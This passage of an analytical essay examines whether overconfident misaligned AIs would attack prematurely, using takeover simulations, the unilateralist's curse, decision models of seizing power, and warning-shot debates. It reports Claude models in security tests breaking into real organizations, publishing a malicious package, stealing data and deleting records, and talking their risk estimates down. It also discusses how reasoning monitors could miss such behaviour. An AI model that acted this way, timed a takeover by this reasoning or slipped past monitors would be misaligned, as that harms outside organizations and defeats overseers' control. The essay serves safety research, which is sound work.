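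About two thirds of the AIs guess within two years of the right answer, but the time of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. The lowest of a thousand such guesses is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the first attack comes after an average of 10 − 3.24 × 2 ≈ 3.5 years. titotal reports the most common result, 3.8 years, instead of the average. With ten AIs the average is 6.9 years, and with three it is 8.3.

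The first attack comes on time only if no AI guesses too low. Each AI has an even chance of guessing too low, so the chance that none does is one in eight with three AIs and about one in a thousand with ten.

The simulation doesn't show how likely an attack after 3.5 years is to succeed. An AI that waited the full ten years would still fail one time in five, and one that attacked early might succeed. The results also depend on the assumptions that the AIs make independent errors, that they all exist from the start, and that none of them allows for the possibility that it is the most optimistic.

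### When the AIs make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because developers train leading models on much of the same text with similar methods. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually made the same forecasts, and most of those shared forecasts were wrong.

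Suppose the errors of any two AIs have a correlation of 0.9. Then 90% of the variance in each AI's error comes from a part that all the AIs share, and 10% comes from a part separate to each AI. Only the separate parts make one AI attack before another, and their standard deviation is 2 × √0.1 = 0.63 years. On average, the first of a thousand AIs then attacks after 10 − 3.24 × 0.63 years, or about 8 years.

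| Number of AIs | First attack, independent errors | Chance it comes on time | First attack, correlation of 0.9 | Chance it comes on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% | 9.5 years | 39% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 9.0 years | 31% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | almost zero | 7.9 years | 14% |

Correlation therefore weakens the argument considerably, but it also means that people might face many underprepared attackers at once instead of a single one with no chance of success. The shared error has a standard deviation of 1.9 years, so about one time in six the typical AI would attack at least 1.9 years too soon. The AIs would also attack closer together. The middle two thirds of them would attack over about four years if their errors were independent, but over little more than one year if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

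### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the same effect among people who mean well. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. Many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

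Suppose a step has a true value V, which is negative, and each of N agents estimates V with an independent error. An agent takes the step if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one agent takes the step is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent takes the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it rises to about 50% with four agents and about 82% with ten. The highest estimate gets worse as the group grows, even though the average estimate gets more accurate.

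Agents can correct for the curse without talking to one another. Sensible bidders at an auction ask what the prize is probably worth if their bid is the highest, and offer less than their first estimate. Likewise, an agent that could act alone can ask what the action is worth if everyone else has judged it a mistake. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone agent should act if it estimates the action's value to be above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

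An AI in titotal's simulation could do the same. If it knew that it had 999 rivals with independent errors, it could work out that the AI with the earliest date has probably guessed about 6.5 years too early, and add 6.5 years to its own guess. If all thousand AIs did this, the first attack would come after ten years on average. But if only ten of them failed to make the correction, the first attack would come after about 6.9 years.

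The size of the correction depends on how many AIs there are and how correlated their errors are, which a secretive AI may not know. It should add 6.5 years if there are a thousand AIs with independent errors, 3 if there are ten, and 2 if there are a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.9. The AI gets some evidence by waiting. If its planned date arrives and no other AI has attacked, either it has few rivals or they all think they need longer.

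The AIs could do better still by comparing estimates. The average of a thousand independent guesses would typically be off by only 0.06 years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would still be off by about 1.9 years. The agents Bostrom and colleagues describe want the same outcome, so they have a reason to share what they know. Misaligned AIs with different aims would have to find and trust each other before they could do this. titotal argues that even if 90% of them were perfectly rational, the other 10% could destroy that trust, and that people might discover a large conspiracy.

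### Fast progress, caution and training

In a second simulation, titotal released the AIs one after another over five years. As they improved, the preparation they needed fell from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their guesses fell from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median first attacker attacked 7.6 years too early.

Early AIs have a head start in this version, but faster progress reduces it. An accurate AI released at the end of the five years needs one more year to prepare, so it attacks in year 6. An AI released at the start needs 10 years, but it attacks before year 6 if it guesses that it needs less than 6. That guess is more than 1.33 standard deviations too low, which happens about 9% of the time. The table shows the same comparison for other rates of progress. All rows except the second use titotal's figures.

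| Period of releases | Preparation needed, first and last AI | Standard deviation of first AI's guess | Accurate last AI attacks | Chance that first AI attacks sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years, 1 year | 3 years | Year 6 | 9% |
| 6 months | 10 years, 1 year | 3 years | Year 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50 years | 70 years, 1 year | 10 years | Year 51 | 3% |
| 50 years | 100 years, 1 year | 10 years | Year 51 | Less than one in a million |

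These are the chances for a single early AI, so a 3% chance is enough to produce a premature attack if there are many early AIs. In the last row, everyone initially believes that a takeover would take many decades, so even very optimistic AIs are still preparing when much more capable ones arrive. A sudden leap in ability could also prevent a premature attack, because the early AIs wouldn't have time to act. titotal considers such a leap extremely unlikely, and adds that weaker AIs might attack before it begins.

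Cautious AIs might wait until they were almost certain to win. But a single less cautious AI could attack early, and waiting for near-certainty doesn't help much if an AI's estimate of its chances is badly wrong, as KataGo's was against the adversary.

Training and competition might also remove the AIs with the worst judgement. An AI that overrates itself will lose money if it trades shares and waste effort if it does research, so developers have a reason to fix or replace it. This should reduce errors on tasks whose results come quickly, and some of the improvement may carry over to harder judgements. But even if this halved the standard deviation of the guesses in titotal's first simulation, the first of a thousand AIs would still attack 3.2 years early.

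Developers might also stop the clumsy early attempts. If their safeguards work only against weak systems, the first attempt to get through could come from an AI capable of winning.

### Deluded AIs and desperate ones

An AI can also attack at bad odds that it has judged correctly. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by seizing power. The AI earns a reward r at each step while it is running, and values each step's reward at γ times the one before. People shut it down with probability p at each step. Waiting is then worth

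r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Seizing power brings a one-time loss C but secures the reward r at every step from the next one on, so it is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, waiting is worth about 50r and seizing power is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore gains by seizing power if C is less than about 49r.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, so the AI can't misjudge its chances. To allow for misjudgment, suppose the attempt succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends in a shutdown. Seizing power is then worth qγr/(1 − γ) − C. The table shows the minimum q that makes the attempt worthwhile when C is zero and γ is 0.99.

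| Risk of shutdown at each step | Value of waiting | Attempt worthwhile if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91r | 92% |
| 1% | 50r | 51% |
| 10% | 9r | 9% |
| 50% | 2r | 2% |

Suppose an AI faces a 1% risk of shutdown and has a 30% chance of victory, but believes its chance is 80%. It gives up 50r for an attempt that it thinks is worth 80r but is really worth 30r. Another AI faces a 10% risk of shutdown and knows that it has only a 20% chance of victory. It gives up 9r for an attempt worth 20r, so the gamble is rational even though it will probably fail.

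In Saklakov's model, the AI either acts at once or never, because its chances don't improve while it waits. In most cases, though, they would improve. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning now and would have an 80% chance in five years. It should wait if it has at least a 37.5% chance (0.3/0.8) of still being able to act by then. This means it should act now only if its chance of losing the opportunity is more than about 18% each year.

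An AI that waits might lose its chance to act. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training could change the AI's goals, or its developers could abandon it because they have a better model or because the board fired the chief executive. For the AI, a successor with different goals might be as bad as a shutdown. The essay suggests that an AI would weigh how fast its goals are drifting against how fast its chances of success are improving. It could get either rate wrong, so it might act too early even if its estimate of its chance of winning were well calibrated.

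Rivals also give a misaligned AI a reason to act early. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes a scenario called "The wars of the desperate AIs", in which many misaligned AIs attack despite knowing that they will probably fail. Each expects its chances to get even worse if it waits and a more capable rival acts first.

Better self-knowledge would stop a deluded AI, which attacks because it overestimates its chances. A desperate AI already knows its odds, so preventing its attempt would require a better alternative to attacking. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably consider less risky ways to get what it wants before attempting a takeover, as people usually do.

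A deal with humans might be one such alternative, but overconfidence can prevent it. Suppose an AI and humanity both want some resource, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the resource's value by fighting over it. If both know the AI would win 30% of the time, the AI should accept anything above 20% of the resource and humanity anything above 60%, so many splits would satisfy both. If the AI instead thinks it would win 60% of the time, while people still think they would win 70%, the AI wants at least 50% of the resource and people want at least 60%, so no split can satisfy both.

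The philosopher Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. It is hard to measure what an AI can do or to understand how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Each side would also struggle to make promises the other could believe.

### Whether the attempt would look like a plan

All of this assumes that a misaligned AI can follow a plan long enough to carry out an attack. Hägele and colleagues studied whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They split squared error into two parts:

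error = bias² + variance

Suppose we ask an AI many times how long it needs to prepare, and the right answer is ten years. If it always says 6 years, its squared error is 16, all from bias. If it says 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its squared error is still 16, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error that came from variance for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger this share was. Even among answers to the same science question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent but about equally accurate. On a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

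As models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, early attempts to gain power may often fail partway through or never reach the planning stage.

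The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because error-incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model that halves its bias and leaves its variance unchanged becomes more "incoherent" while getting better at the task. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had not pointed them towards a significantly different goal. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The models they tested are also all well behind those of late 2026.

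Inconsistency could also make a premature attempt more likely. If a thousand copies of the AI that answers 6 or 14 each act on their own answer, about five hundred will attack four years too soon, even though the AI is right on average. So even identical AIs can suffer from the unilateralist's curse. A careful AI could avoid this by averaging many of its own answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged repeated answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias remained.

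### What tests of current models add

The experiments by Barkan and colleagues support two parts of the argument, since all the models they tested overestimated their chances of success, and the models mostly acted as those estimates implied. If misaligned AIs were also overconfident, the guesses in titotal's first simulation would average less than ten years. If they averaged eight, the first of a thousand AIs with independent errors would attack after about 1.5 years instead of 3.5. With three AIs, this two-year shift would matter more than the differences between the AIs.

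The experiments are weaker evidence about whether such an AI would attack. The models had no hostile aims, faced no threatening rival, and lost little when they failed. Several of them turned down more tasks after failing, which suggests that some AIs would become more cautious after small setbacks.

Barkan and colleagues think that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits several risks from misalignment, but warn that the models' calibration could improve rapidly. An AI that judged itself better would make fewer hopeless attempts. If it was still misaligned, it would also be more likely to wait until it could win, and people would lose the warning that an early failure might have given.

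### What a failed attempt would bring

titotal expects such warnings to be effective. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades, and the Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. After several attacks by AIs, titotal expects governments to regulate AI severely or ban it. A failed attack might also set off others, because AIs that expected a crackdown would have less to gain by waiting.

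A very early failed attack should greatly raise our estimate of how many misaligned AIs are waiting, unless the AIs are much worse at guessing than we thought. In titotal's first simulation, an attack within four years happens 74% of the time with a thousand AIs but only 0.4% of the time with three. A long period without attempts would be mildly reassuring, although it could also happen if the AIs were patient.

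Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, from their book's supplement, that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any failure we saw would come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they need to build smarter AIs that are harder to trick.

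They also doubt that developers would know what to fix. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

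*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions a warning must meet to prompt an effective response. It has to come early enough, and be sudden, shocking and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable policy has to be ready. The post concludes that a warning that meets all these conditions may never come. A pandemic caused with the help of AI might fail as a warning because nobody could prove where the pathogen came from, and because people might want more AI to fight it. Cyberattacks might fail because the public had become used to them.

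An open bid for power by an AI would meet some of these conditions more fully, because its cause would be clearer and fewer people would defend it. But an attempt that failed early might look like another software fault, and it might not surprise anyone if many small incidents had come first.

A feeble attack could falsely reassure people. The AI that attacks first is likely to be among the worst at judging its own chances, and it may be just as bad at carrying out its plan, so its failure would be weak evidence of how a more competent AI would do. titotal thinks a single failure might mislead people in this way, but a series of increasingly strong attacks would not.

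A failed attempt could also teach other misaligned AIs which defences exist and how people respond, so later attempts might be better planned. The failure would partly serve as a rehearsal, which the original argument assumes is impossible. Defenders would learn from it too, and which side benefits more probably depends on how quickly each can change its methods.

An AI that fails to take control can still do enormous damage. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to threaten a global catastrophe, which he defines as killing at least ten million people. An AI could have this advantage through skill in biological or cyber warfare alone. The disorder after such a catastrophe could also make it harder for countries to cooperate against the next dangerous AI.

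Overconfidence could make this outcome more likely. Releasing a deadly virus is much easier than running the world afterwards, so an AI that wrongly believed it could run the world might still succeed in releasing the virus. It might kill most of the people who keep its power stations running, then shut down when the electricity failed. The proponent of the 2023 argument listed possible results ranging from a useful warning to a lifeless Earth, but gave no probabilities.

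titotal concludes that people should plan defences against AIs that can be beaten. Many who worry about superintelligence neglect this because they think that no defence would work against one. But if the first attacker is weaker and has misjudged its chances, monitoring and ordinary security could determine how many people it kills.

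## How overconfidence could do harm without hostile aims

Some people who work on AI safety think too little attention goes to the danger of an AI that is trying to help but is wrong about what it is doing. Monitoring and ordinary security can stop an AI that is trying to do harm, but they do much less to prevent this kind of mistake. These people expect developers to use the first very powerful AIs to build superintelligence. If those AIs overrate their ability to make a successor safe, they could build a dangerous one despite good intentions. They could make the same mistake about another technology or a new institution, such as an automated system for settling disputes between countries.

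The argument's proponents also think that training is more likely to produce an overconfident AI than one that secretly plots against its developers. Models learn from text by people who are often overconfident, and current models already overrate themselves. A plotting AI would need a secret goal and the skill to hide it.

Overconfidence can make an AI skip the checks that would have corrected it. Suppose an AI can release a successor now or spend a year on tests that would halve the risk of disaster, and that a year's delay is as bad as 2 percentage points of extra risk. If the true risk is 20%, the tests would remove 10 points, which is worth the delay. But if the AI estimates the risk at 1%, it will expect the tests to remove only half a point, so it will release the successor now.

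### Why a search for deception could miss it

Researchers who look for deception compare what an AI says with what it seems to represent internally, or read its reasoning for signs of bad intent. An overconfident AI with no bad intent passes both tests if it says its design is 99% safe and also represents it that way internally. Studying its internals might still show how it arrived at the figure. But if the AI has never considered some way the design could fail, researchers won't find that omission in its internals unless they already know what is missing.

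Restricting what the AI can do leaves a similar gap, because people could read its design, miss the flaw and build it themselves without the AI breaking any rule. Ordinary tests would probably expose an AI that was overconfident about everything long before anyone trusted it with a successor, but they are less likely to expose one that is overconfident mainly about work nobody can check, because tests need answers that somebody can check.

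### Objections to the argument

One objection is that overconfidence is a minor lack of skill that will disappear without special effort. A capable AI might correct itself, and developers have good reasons to correct it, since nobody wants to buy an agent that misjudges its own work. This commercial pressure should be strong for software but weak for research into the safety of systems that don't exist yet, where customers can't tell whether a confident judgment is sound. One defender of the argument estimated perhaps a 30% chance that the first AIs capable of "scary things" will need far more experience than people do to learn from a mistake.

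A second objection is that "overconfident" here just means "mistaken". If all AI developers lowered all their probabilities by the same amount, their decisions about safety might hardly change. Some of their errors may come from too little confidence, as when a developer decides that nobody can predict how advanced AI will behave and so waits to see.

The objection is right that a single false belief about a successor isn't overconfidence in the sense of a systematic excess of confidence, and that a single project can't reveal such an excess. But the false belief could be dangerous whatever we call it. People are already competent enough to build dangerous technology while reasoning badly about it, so an AI could be too. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because lowering every confidence estimate by ten percentage points would help an AI that is uniformly too sure of itself but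 wouldn't correct a wrong theory of how its successor will behave.

Even if better AIs soon replace them, early AIs shape the conditions under which people build their successors. They may write the training code, choose which safety research to pursue and advise governments on whether to slow down. A well-calibrated early AI could tell people that it doesn't know how to make a successor safe and help them arrange a delay, but an overconfident one wouldn't warn them in time.

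Good calibration might not be enough to prevent harm, though. A company in a race might reject its model's advice to slow down, and could retrain the model until it agreed to continue. That training would reward the model for expressing unfounded confidence. Improving an AI's judgment also wouldn't improve the judgment of the people using it, who might insist on plans the AI considers reckless.

### Break-ins during security tests

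Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. Each model was taking a security test in which it had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

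Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated organizations after its assigned target shut down. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't abandon its task. A search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

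The three models it studied closely held different false beliefs, and when researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered information, different things stopped them:

| Model | False belief | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | A flat statement that the system was live; weaker evidence changed what it said but not what it did |
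| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby systems were targets for other contestants | Text inserted into its reasoning saying that the environment was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The real company was a permitted target | Clues that nobody had authorized the attack, though not every time |

Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), blamed the incidents mostly on the false instruction. The company treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models had written.

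The main evidence for biased reasoning comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its steps. This comparison exaggerates the bias because the copies saw each piece without the surrounding context, and a model that has been told it is in a simulation should need stronger evidence to conclude that a system is real.

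But the false instruction can't explain why the model became surer over time that its actions wouldn't affect real systems. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, that share was close to zero, although the instruction hadn't changed and the model had kept seeing evidence that its environment was real. That evidence should have made it less sure. If an agent starts with a 5% probability that its environment is real, then makes five independent observations that are each twice as likely in a real environment, the probability should rise to about 63% (from odds of 1:19 to 32:19).

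Recklessness played a large part too. In reruns, researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that the target was real, just before it settled on its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still carried on in about 45% of the reruns, roughly as often as before. In another test, it estimated a 5% chance that the target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less.

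Even if the 5% estimate had been accurate, it would not have justified continuing. If finishing the exercise has benefit b and attacking a real target does harm h, continuing makes sense only when 0.95b is greater than 0.05h, so the harm must be less than 19 times the benefit. Breaking into a stranger's database to pass a test surely does more harm than that. At 1%, the limit rises to 99 times the benefit, so lowering the estimate made the same action easier to justify.

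The internal research model is a better example of overconfidence than Opus 4.7. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it wasn't, as it did again in 75% of reruns. It stopped once it recognized a real company, but it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but was wrong to think it had permission, and it was reckless because it hardly ever questioned whether it did.

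These incidents also partly support the worry about inspection. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity found signs of "this is real" in 19% of the steps in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. The company considers this weak evidence, since the tools can produce made-up explanations. If the signs are genuine, the model's stated certainty was partly insincere, and inspection is more likely to work than it would be with an AI that fully believed what it said.

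In a later simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after they said they were in a simulation. They were right this time, so it is hard to tell from this result how they would act on real systems.

### Whether AIs can judge safety research

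An AI that helps to build its successor will have to decide which safety ideas to trust. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), tested a modest version of this skill. They had ten safety researchers score research proposals written by a Claude model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one, and asked 19 models to predict which proposal that was.

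Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60% right, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. The average across all the models was about 52%, and guessing would give 50%. Even the top score may be largely due to luck, because if 19 people tossed coins for 92 pairs, the best would get about 60% right on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which suggests some real skill. All nine tested models that came out after Fable 5 scored lower, including Claude Opus 5, which got 51% right.

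The human figure of 77% somewhat overstates how often researchers agree, because it covers only comparisons that someone felt strongly about after discussion. Before the discussions, and counting judgments made with any level of confidence, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time. One person supplied about 40% of the preferences, so the test measures agreement with a small group of experts, who may themselves be wrong about which research would make AI safer.

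Part of the models' trouble was that they often rewarded a proposal for answering its prompt closely, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs written for a shared prompt rose by 17 percentage points. A bias like this should be fairly easy to fix once somebody has found it.

These figures measure accuracy, and a model that is right 52% of the time is well calibrated if it reports 52% confidence. The models also gave a probability for each pair, and swapping the order of the two proposals changed it by up to 25 points. If a model gives a proposal a 65% chance of winning when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the two estimates must be off by at least 12.5 points on average, whatever the true probability is. So the models' confidence is unreliable, though it could be too high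 or too low.

A test of 12 leading models provides more direct evidence of optimism. The models judged whether real research proposals were scientifically sound, and with ordinary instructions they approved 74% of the unsound ones on average. If half of all proposals were unsound, and a model with that error rate approved every sound one, only 57% of its approvals would be correct. Telling the models to be harsher reduced these false approvals but made them reject many more sound proposals. Similarly, GPT-5.2-Codex became more pessimistic about both good and bad patches when told to look for bugs.

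AI agents do much better at research when they can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

An agent doesn't need good calibration for this kind of work. Suppose one in twenty of its ideas works, but the agent is certain that all of them will. If it can test 60 of them independently, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Without a test, it would adopt its first idea and be right 5% of the time. Success on measurable faults is therefore encouraging for those faults, but it is little evidence of whether the same agents would recognize a bad plan for controlling a system more capable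 than themselves.

### Training on forecasts

The argument's proponents favour training AIs to seek the truth as a good scientist would, with forecasting as a test of progress. A model would give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and developers would grade the forecasts with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Because nobody knows the answers in advance, the model can't do well by remembering them.

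Current models may be able to learn this, since the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were well calibrated when they guessed how long people had lived. But that task relies on stable statistics, and it is harder to be well calibrated when forecasting an election or the effect of a new technology.

The remedy's main proponent doubts that there are enough forecasting questions to train on, but this seems the smaller problem. Developers could ask how a patient's illness will progress, what next month's official statistics will show, or whether a clinical trial will finish on time, and collect the answers as they arrive.

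A more serious doubt is that a good forecaster of world events may not be well calibrated about its own work. In experiments on current models, training on one kind of confidence judgment has often carried over poorly to another. Training could therefore include the model's own work. Before changing a program, the model could forecast whether the tests will pass, and before running an experiment, it could forecast the result. Hathidara's agent learned to predict many of its own failures this way, within one text-based game.

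The score used in training also matters, because the most important estimates for a dangerous project are small probabilities of disaster. Under the Brier score, stating 70% when the true chance is 60% worsens the score by 0.01 on average. Stating a 0.1% risk when the true risk is 1% worsens it by only 0.00008, although the estimate is ten times too low. Training a model on the Brier score would therefore do almost nothing to correct its errors about small risks.

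A logarithmic score would do much better. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same two errors would receive penalties of about 0.023 and 0.014. Damani and colleagues had to avoid this score because their model could get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer. That problem doesn't arise when the model forecasts events it can't influence, but it could when the model forecasts how its own work will turn out.

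Even with a suitable score, a model needs hundreds of results to learn that a risk is 1% rather than 0.1%. Developers can collect that many for small experiments, and perhaps for small models trained to stand in for a successor. They can't for the release of a superintelligence, so confidence about the risk of that release would have to rest on an untested assumption that what the model learned from smaller cases still applies.
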